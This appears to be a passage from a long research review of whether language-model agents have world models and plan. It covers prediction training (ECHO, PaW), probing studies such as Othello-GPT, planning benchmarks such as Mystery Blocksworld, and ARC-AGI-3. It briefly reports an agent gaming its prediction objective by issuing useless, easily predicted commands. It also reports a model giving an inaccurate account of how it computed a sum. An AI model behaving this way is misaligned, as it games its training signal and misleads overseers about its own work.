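L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning term. L_env measures how poorly the model predicts the N tokens of terminal output, on average, and λ sets its weight. The method needs no extra runs, because the network has already processed those tokens. The weight has to be small. The researchers used 0.05 and found that at 0.2 the agent could start issuing useless commands whose output was easy to predict.

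TerminalBench-2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and each model attempted each task five times. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts with ECHO, compared with 12 with ordinary reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 48, compared with 23. The success rates remain very low, but they roughly doubled. ECHO is close to the simplest way of training on observations, a method Patel had heard works poorly.

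Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the output of commands issued by a stronger model. ECHO improved these predictions sharply. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed them, even though it made the agents more successful, which is some evidence, at least at this scale, against the argument that competence requires a world model. However, the agents might still have improved at predicting the few details that mattered, which an average over all tokens could hide.

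ECHO added little to a model that had already imitated about 15,000 expert demonstrations, raising its success rate from 7.6% to 7.9%. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) also applied ECHO to models trained on expert runs, with mixed results. The success rate of single attempts rose from 5.6% to 5.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model but fell from 12.3% to 9.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Learning to predict may therefore partly substitute for demonstrations.

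Zhang and colleagues' own method adds prediction earlier, while the model is imitating the expert runs. Developers usually train the model on the expert's actions but not on the terminal output. The researchers found that this made the model worse at predicting output than it had been before. Including the output made little difference at first, but it changed the results of later reinforcement learning. The smaller model succeeded on 7.2% of single attempts, compared with 5.6% without the output training. The larger model did slightly worse on single attempts, at 11.0% compared with 12.3%, but with 16 attempts per task it solved 27.0% of tasks compared with 23.6%. It still used a wider range of commands, which helps only if something can identify the attempt that worked.

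Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, tested a similar method, PaW, on household, shopping and search tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% on household tasks and from 60.6% to 68.6% on shopping. To test whether the agent was learning what its actions do, they also trained it with observations shuffled among different actions. Success then reached only 72.2% on household tasks and 61.2% on shopping, so most of the gain depended on matching each action with its own result. PaW added about 2% to training time and no overhead when running the agent.

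PaW also reduces the influence of unpredictable tokens, such as product codes. With the standard loss, which heavily penalises errors on these tokens, the agent did worse than with no prediction training. LeCun favours predicting representations instead of pixels for a similar reason.

Later papers are more selective about what to predict. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that accurate prediction and good decisions are different goals. Its method has the agent state what it understands and what it is unsure about, and builds the training targets from those statements. This worked better than predicting the next observation across the models and environments tested. *Model What Matters* (2026) selects the observations that the agent's later responses show were relevant. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) returns to a separate world model,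 but uses it during training to estimate how each candidate action would affect success. For an agent about to delete a folder, these methods would favour learning whether a copy exists over learning to reproduce the timestamps in a file listing.

### Cost and stronger models

Consulting a simulator takes extra calls at every decision. An agent that considers three actions and looks three steps ahead has nine states to predict before it acts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, WebDreamer used seven times as many input tokens as the plain agent for a gain of 3 points, which isn't worth the extra computation. R-WoM needs fewer calls because it writes out each multi-step simulation in one call. Its selective version considers several actions only when the model is unsure, which cuts the number of simulations by more than 80%. This version kept a gain of about 7 points with 9% more input tokens and roughly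 a third more output. The extra computation is therefore a good argument against simulating every step, but not against simulating the few where the model is unsure.

It is less clear whether better models will make the additions unnecessary. The plain agent's success rate doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet adding R-WoM still raised it by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for the older model. R-WoM prevented 14% of the older model's failures and 21% of the newer one's. But R-WoM also supplies tutorials, so some of its gain may come from information about a particular program that even a stronger model would lack.

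PaW adds no outside information, and its benefit shrank as models grew. On shopping tasks, the gain fell from 8.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.0 at 7 billion and 2.4 at 14 billion. ECHO's gain on TerminalBench-2.0, however, was larger at 14 billion parameters than at 8 billion. The strongest models in any of these experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the models that learned to predict during reinforcement learning were far smaller. These trends may therefore not hold for current agents.

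The extra calls are most useful before irreversible steps. In the earlier example of 50 such steps, a simulator that caught half of the disasters beforehand would raise the agent's chance of getting through them all from about 60% to about 78%. The agent would need to simulate only one step at each of those points, so errors would not accumulate over a long simulation.

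## Whether language models represent the world or patterns in text

A separate world model is worth adding only if the language model's own predictions fall short, and researchers disagree about what those predictions are based on. Some think a network trained on text stores a vast number of correlations between words, which fail wherever the training text is a poor guide. Others think the network predicts text well because it has learned to represent the things the text describes. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues lists evidence for and against world models.

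### What would count as evidence

Good performance alone is weak evidence that a language model represents the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full. If each of the seven columns can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

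Researchers can also look inside the network. As it processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a much smaller model that researchers train to read one piece of information from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum

ŷ = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations and ŷ is the estimate. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information.

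Recovering the board position from a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses the position. The moves of a board game already determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from a network that had only copied the moves. Training the same probe on a network with random weights gives some idea of how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. But even a weak probe can find information that has no effect on what the network does next.

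A stronger test is to change the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, leave the text alone, and see whether the output changes to match. In the disk-space example, suppose a probe of the agent's activations indicates that the folder has a backup. If researchers changed the activations to indicate that the folder was the only copy, and the agent then archived it instead of deleting it, that would be good evidence that the agent's choice depends on this representation.

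### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on a small language model they had trained to predict Othello moves. Each move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

The model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of tokens, one for each square played, with nothing to indicate that there was a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation doesn't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of them from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

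A small neural network used as a probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. The researchers then adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output changed for a single square. They checked the model's top predictions against the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, down from 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so it is hard to explain the result as recall of similar games.

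Linear probes for disc colour had error rates of at least 20% in that experiment. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that they failed because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than its colour. Since "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, no single weighted sum of the activations gives the colour throughout the game. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. This strengthens the case that the network represents the board, because a linear probe has little capacity to compute the position itself. Adding a fixed vector to the activations was also enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position.

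*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board. These models also trained on Othello games, so the result shows what such networks can learn from lists of moves but is weaker evidence of what they learn from ordinary text.

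### Maps of space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in models that had learned from ordinary text. They gave the Llama-2 models tens of thousands of names of places, people, artworks and news headlines, and trained linear probes to predict each one's coordinates or date. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the results were:

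| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.75 |

However, the map may have come from the probe rather than the network. Suppose the network encodes only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's latitude from its training examples and assign it to every place in that country. It would then look quite accurate, even though the network did not encode where any country is.

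Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the true location, so chance is 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the network encodes location, since the network might instead use a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders.

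They also showed that changing a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model could change the decade it gave for a famous work. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, followed this up with a larger intervention on the same model. He fitted a curve through the activations that traces the years from 1950 to 2020, and then pushed the activations for a title towards the point for a chosen year z:

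x ← x + α φ(z),

where φ(z) is that point and α sets the strength of the push. The model became more likely to complete a sentence about the work's release with a year close to z. The effect varied a good deal with the chosen year and fell sharply after layer 15 of 32, so the steering was only partly successful. Modell also found that his probe's features could be rearranged so that they separated decades and many US states, which keeps alive the possibility that the network's map consists partly of categories.

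### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran a different test on networks trained on directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest routes based on real taxi journeys, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and a third from random walks. All three almost always gave a legal next turn, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

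The researchers then tested whether each network treated the city as one consistent map. Two drivers who reach the same intersection by different routes, and are heading for the same destination, can take the same turns from then on. In the *compression* test, the researchers checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after two such routes. A continuation counted as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The *distinction* test used routes that led to different situations and checked whether the network allowed the continuations that are possible after one route but not the other.

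They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. The last four columns show the share of routes that were still valid at each per-turn probability of a detour.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
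| Shortest, with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first network's training examples averaged about 40 tokens. At that length, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of its routes, and about a third of its routes failed. A single detour was therefore usually enough to ruin a route, even though a probe correctly identified the network's current intersection 91% of the time.

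The study's best-known result is a map of Manhattan that the researchers reconstructed from a network's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone do not explain the flaws in the network's map.

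But that map came from the network trained on random walks, which handled detours very well. A network can therefore have an inconsistent map and still act reliably. The compression test is also strict, because a network fails if it allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The variety of the training routes best predicts success with detours in this experiment. The network trained with altered street lengths had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the random-walk network, but it failed as badly as the small one.

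Random training data also worked better in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the compression and distinction tests and kept playing legally after researchers forced some of its moves. The version trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as researchers forced its moves. Random games include many unusual positions that good players avoid.

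Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, which gave it a compression score of only 0.21. GPT-4 is an old model, so we can't infer from its score how consistent current models are.

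### Orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's knowledge carries over to a new task. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, from the rule that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

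F = G m₁m₂ / r²

between a planet and its sun, where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law by training it further on 1% of the correct forces in our solar system and having it predict the rest. Limited data are consistent with several rules, and a learner's tendency to favour some over others is called its *inductive bias*. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to find a rule that depends on them, but this network's predictions were poor. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions.

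The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a very simple learning method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time, so the task was possible.

In a smaller experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the correct force for ten of them. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. The masses don't change within a system, so a solver who guessed the inverse-square law could have worked out every missing value from one known value. But the models weren't told that the numbers were forces. They could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the experiment mostly shows that they failed to recognise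 when it applied. It used only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed largely because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, and the network never fully learned how they were arranged. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

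Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training to stop errors from growing. They also varied how many past positions it could use. In Newton's mechanics two are enough, because they give both position and velocity:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. When the network could use only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, the figure for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. The network with the longer history also made better predictions.

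So a network that does not represent forces may still have a coherent model, namely Kepler's. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not edit the activations, so they did not establish whether the network used the quantities they found. Their simulations were also simpler than the original ones. But the result is a good reason not to infer that a network has no world model just because it lacks Newton's law.

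An observer of an undisturbed orbit needs only its ellipse. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer applies, but a model based on forces can include the engine's push. Training on undisturbed orbits does little to make a network learn the force-based model that an agent would need.

### Encoding the present and predicting an effect

These probes mostly found state representations, not world models in the narrow sense. Othello-GPT can predict which moves are legal by encoding the current board, without working out how each move would change it. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps as an ingredient of a causal world model rather than the model itself.

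The Othello research's closest evidence that a network represents the effects of actions concerns the discs flipped by the latest move. Nanda and colleagues used a probe to read these flips from the network's activations. Editing the flips in the activations changed the predicted moves in roughly the right way, with 0.49 errors per position compared with 1.69 without the edit. The network therefore computes how a move changed the board. However, this result concerns a move already made, whereas a planner needs to know the effects of moves it is only considering.

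Evidence about whether larger models represent the effects of actions comes mainly from asking them to predict those effects. In the *From Word to World* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often predicted the exact next state of a household or an online shop after seeing only three examples, though its errors were frequent enough to matter. A table of word correlations would be unlikely to predict such detailed states so well. In the ECHO experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning improved agents' success much more than their predictions, so an agent's skill is not a reliable guide to how well it predicts. This is so even if broad enough competence requires some predictive knowledge, as the theorem about general agents implies.

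A direct test would change what the network encodes about an action's effect. For example, researchers could find the activations that distinguish a command that moves files to a recycle bin from one that erases them, swap those activations, and check whether the agent becomes more careful with the recycle-bin command. Neither the Othello edits nor Modell's steering does this, and both used networks far smaller than those in current agents.

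### Many rules of thumb or one model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that their networks behave as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They cite two 2024 papers, by jylin04 and colleagues and by Nikankin and colleagues, that describe the computations inside networks trained on Othello and mathematics as "bags of heuristics". Late in a game of Othello, for example, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rule that looks for empty squares with a few simple features will usually find a legal move without using the full position.

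Some evidence suggests that Othello-GPT uses such shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes the legal moves before the layer where it represents the whole board correctly, and that this happens more often towards the end. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the board, the networks often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as predicting legal moves required.

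But a network can have both shortcuts and a world model. Editing Othello-GPT's board representation still changed its predictions late in the game, with only 0.11 errors per position. In Vafa and colleagues' own experiments, a network that first learned to predict moves was 96% accurate at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75% without that training. It is hard to see why rules about legal moves alone would help so much with counting discs.

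The two readings predict different mistakes by an agent. If an agent has one coherent model, an error in it should appear wherever it is relevant. An agent that wrongly represents a folder as backed up would call it safe to delete, leave it out of the next backup and tell the user that a copy exists. These mistakes would be easy to trace to one false belief, and correcting it should fix them all.

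An agent that relies on many partial rules should make mistakes that depend on how it reached a situation or how someone described it. Suppose it moves a file with `mv` in one run, and in another copies it with `cp` and deletes the original with `rm`. Both runs leave the same files in the same places, but the agent might look for the file in the new folder after the first run and in the old one after the second. It might also correctly say, when asked, that a folder has no backup, and then delete the folder during a clean-up because a different rule applies there. Correcting one of these mistakes would not prevent the other. This is the compression test applied to agents, and *Belief-State Engine* tries to solve the same problem.

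If the partial-rules reading is right, language models should also fail suddenly in unfamiliar situations, as when a single detour ruined a taxi route. Language-model agents often face similar disruptions, such as a failed command or a missing file, and the best of them still finish long tasks. This suggests that they are less brittle than the network trained on shortest routes. They are more like the random-walk network, since their training includes many mistakes and recoveries.

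Language-model agents also have an advantage over all the taxi networks, which had to track their position from the list of turns alone. An agent that is unsure which folder it is in can run `pwd` and read the answer. Inconsistent knowledge therefore matters most before steps that the agent can take only once. I think the evidence shows that language models represent parts of the world and use those representations, but that the consistency of these representations depends heavily on how varied the training was.

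## Whether language-model agents plan toward outcomes

An agent may represent its situation accurately and still act out of habit. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argues that language models cannot plan by themselves. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes them as giant, unreliable memories that retrieve text resembling a plan.

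They divide planning into two jobs. A planner must know what each action requires and does, and it must put the actions in a sequence where no step undoes another. Language models do the first job well, which is enough for advice on organising a wedding, because the people who follow the advice sort out the clashes. But suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that puts A on B first has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, it leaves A underneath both. It has to move C to the table, then put B on C, then A on B.

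Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that a model can check its own plans. Checking is usually easier than solving, but that shouldn't help a system that retrieves its answers. When they had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched, it was as bad at checking solutions as at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct ones. They think the enthusiasm about agents confuses acting with planning, since being able to call tools doesn't guarantee that the calls will produce the intended result. That is true, but people also plan without guarantees, and an agent could plan fairly well without one.

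### Blocks with disguised names

The main evidence comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests from the same research group. Its standard problems involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 actions to solve. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, so a conventional planning program solves one in a fraction of a second. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 and BLOOM, another early model, did poorly on these problems. In a preliminary test, people found the shortest plan 70% of the time.

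A variant called Mystery Blocksworld changes the names of the actions and conditions and leaves everything else alone. "Pick up" might become "attack", for example. The prompt still explains what each action requires and does, so a program that works from the rules is unaffected, whereas a system that recalls solutions to familiar block puzzles loses its cues. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave several models 600 problems of each kind, without worked examples:

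| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

GPT-4 solved only about 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt included a dictionary for translating the names back. A system that could both translate and plan should have done much better, so the early models seem to have been retrieving plans rather than working them out.

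It fits o1-preview less well. This was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. It still solved 37% of the problems when the researchers used new, random strings as names, which it could not have seen in training. For this reason, Valmeekam and colleagues called it an approximate reasoner, whereas they had called its predecessors approximate retrievers. But it solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, such as two blocks each on top of the other. It recognised 27 of these as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54.

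Later models can largely solve the original tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. GPT-5.4 also averaged 28% over four PlanBench tasks, compared with 77% for GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model. A difference in settings, such as how much reasoning each model wrote, may explain this better than a difference in ability. A language model graded the plans, and its totals for the same GPT-5.4 answers to the Mystery problems varied by six percentage points.

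Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a harder test and graded it more strictly. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including blocks problems with up to 477 blocks, and used a validation program to check every plan. They compared the models with classical planners, which use the formal rules to search for a plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

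| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it consistently recognised the puzzle in four domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. Recognition explains little of its success, even though it could have let the model reuse remembered solutions. Replacing the names reduced the model's total from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. Language models can now produce valid plans by themselves.

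Names still affect how well weaker models plan. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, the same 40 blocks problems with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 27 with the original names and 16 with every name replaced. The extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose requirements weren't met.

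### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues don't want to discard language models. In their proposed design, LLM-Modulo, a model suggests plans and other programs decide whether to accept them:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A language model translates the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. Hard checkers test whether the plan is correct. For a blocks problem, a program called VAL runs through the plan using the formal rules. Soft checkers judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
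4. If a hard checker rejects the plan, a controller turns the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. The criticism may say only that the plan is wrong, or it may list every fault.
5. The system releases a plan once all the hard checkers accept it.

Up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker raised success to 82% on ordinary blocks problems and 70% on a delivery task, but only to about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. The checker can reject bad plans, but the model must still generate a correct one. Fifteen independent guesses would include a correct plan 82% of the time if each had an 11% chance of being right, and 10% of the time if each had a 0.7% chance.

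The hard checkers are *sound*, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks their rules. But if those rules allow an agent to delete any folder its user owns, the checkers will accept a plan that deletes the only copy of a thesis. Someone therefore has to supply an accurate world model, as with the Belief-State Engine. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the rules and human experts correct them, once for each domain.

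In La Malfa and colleagues' method, a language model writes the rules and the goal in a formal planning language, and a classical planner finds the plan. The method raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 97.0% to 97.3%. On hard levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20%. One possible reason is that the model gave the planner an incorrect description of the puzzle.

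Some open models still plan much better with help from an outside search. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly solved none of the renamed blocks problems. With an evolutionary search guiding it, gpt-oss-120b did as well as a classical planner on problems with random names.

### Choosing a word one line ahead

These scores don't show whether a model selects a later step before it writes an earlier one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for evidence of this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line.

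When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In the example where they tried the same injection at other points, it had no effect. So the model had chosen a target and then wrote towards it, which we would not expect if it only chose words one at a time.

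However, in the "rabbit" example the model planned only to the end of a seven-word line. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, although their method may have missed some. The model was also planning a word it would write itself, so the experiment doesn't show it predicting how an action would affect anything beyond its own text.

*What's the plan?* (2026) extends the method to open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It averages a model's activity over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracts the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and adds the difference to the model's activity at an early point such as the line break. If the model plans ahead, this should change the rhyme several words later. The paper applies a similar test to answers to questions.

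Research on planning tasks has mostly looked at whether models know which actions are possible. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trained models on valid plans and then probed their activations. The probes distinguished valid actions from invalid ones even in some cases where the models' output probabilities did not. A model may therefore choose an impossible action despite encoding that it is impossible. Adding random walks to the training data improved the models' knowledge of the rules, as it did for the Manhattan taxi networks.

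None of this research found a long plan inside a network. Yet in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Reasoning models could produce plans this long by working them out in text.

### Written reasoning and search

A classical planner computes each new state exactly from the rules and keeps track of the alternatives it hasn't tried. If it exhausts them, it has proved that no plan exists. A reasoning model writes down what it expects an action to do. It can notice that a route has failed and go back, but nothing ensures that the state it wrote down is right or that it has considered every alternative. *Belief-State Engine* makes a related objection about uncertainty, arguing that longer reasoning adds text without accumulating probability. Written reasoning has the advantage of not needing a formal description of the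 problem, since such a description rarely exists for a company's servers.

Written reasoning can still be outcome-directed planning if the predictions in it affect what the model does. The amount of reasoning seems to matter. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, in which the names are disguised, far more than for an ordinary Blocksworld problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. But extra text gives a model extra computation whatever its content, so length alone doesn't show that the predictions affect the model's actions. A better test would be to alter one predicted state in the reasoning and see whether the next action changes to match.

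A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one. Inside the network, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model gave this explanation after answering, so the example is only indirect evidence about reasoning that comes before an action.

A model that reasons correctly may be following a learned procedure rather than comparing possible futures. Twenty blocks can be arranged in more than 10²⁰ ways, but solving a blocks problem doesn't require searching through them. Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block onto the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This procedure solves any solvable blocks problem and moves each block at most twice, but it usually takes more steps than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners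 still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

Sokoban is a better test of looking ahead, because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But Gemini solved more tasks in Floortile, 25 to 21, where robots paint a floor and cannot cross the tiles they have painted. Its success is therefore not limited to tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. Its results suggest that it combines learned procedures with some looking ahead.

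### Research tasks and unfamiliar games

Agents do longer and messier work than these puzzles. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

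An agent is unlikely to finish hours of work by producing text that only looks like a plan, but it doesn't need to have foreseen every step, because it can run its code, read the errors and try again. OpenAI's own code and working habits may also be familiar to its models. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the rise from 23% to 46% could partly reflect a change in those choices. An agent can also fail because it drifts from its goal, so not every failure indicates poor planning.

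ARC-AGI-3 makes the task much less familiar by putting an agent into a series of new game-like environments without explaining the rules. The agent has to discover what its actions do. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

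A model cannot score this well by recalling a plan for a game it has never seen. It has to work out the rules of each game and act on them, which is much closer to what Kambhampati said language models couldn't do. It may have learned general habits for exploring games that help it do this, especially if developers trained it on similar games after March, and some of its success may come from trial and error.

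Changing the harness around the same model raised Astra's score by almost 30 points, so a low score on one harness doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. The perfect score also reflects both the model and the adapted harness. The two scores alone don't show whether that harness let Astra use abilities that the standard one obstructed, for instance by keeping its earlier reasoning available, or did part of the work itself.

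Changing the harness doesn't always matter this much. Salman and colleagues ran two agent systems on the same 100 tasks. OpenClaw fully completed 31% of them and NanoBot 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few tasks.

A harness can also add explicit planning. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that writes a program as its world model of the game. The harness replays the agent's past moves through the program to check that the program reproduces what happened, then uses it to search for a sequence of actions that completes the level. The agent takes one action at a time. If the next screen differs from the prediction, the harness stops recommending the remaining actions, because a program that fits every past move can still be wrong about the next one. This is outcome-directed planning in the full sense, and the parts that predict and search are ordinary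 software outside the language model.

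## Whether language-model agents keep goals and have values of their own

A planner like Tycho's has an explicit goal because it searches for actions that complete a level. A language-model agent's goal is usually just a sentence in its prompt, and Sutton doubts that a language model has goals at all. He could be doubting any of three things, which researchers test separately: whether an agent uses its abilities for the goal in its prompt, whether it keeps to that goal during a long task, and whether it has stable preferences that nobody stated.

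An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the disk-space example, it might know how to check for backups but not do it. It might check carefully for the first fifty folders and then stop. Or it might consistently keep source code and delete photographs, although the user never expressed a preference.

### Correcting for ability

An agent that does a task badly may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

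GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

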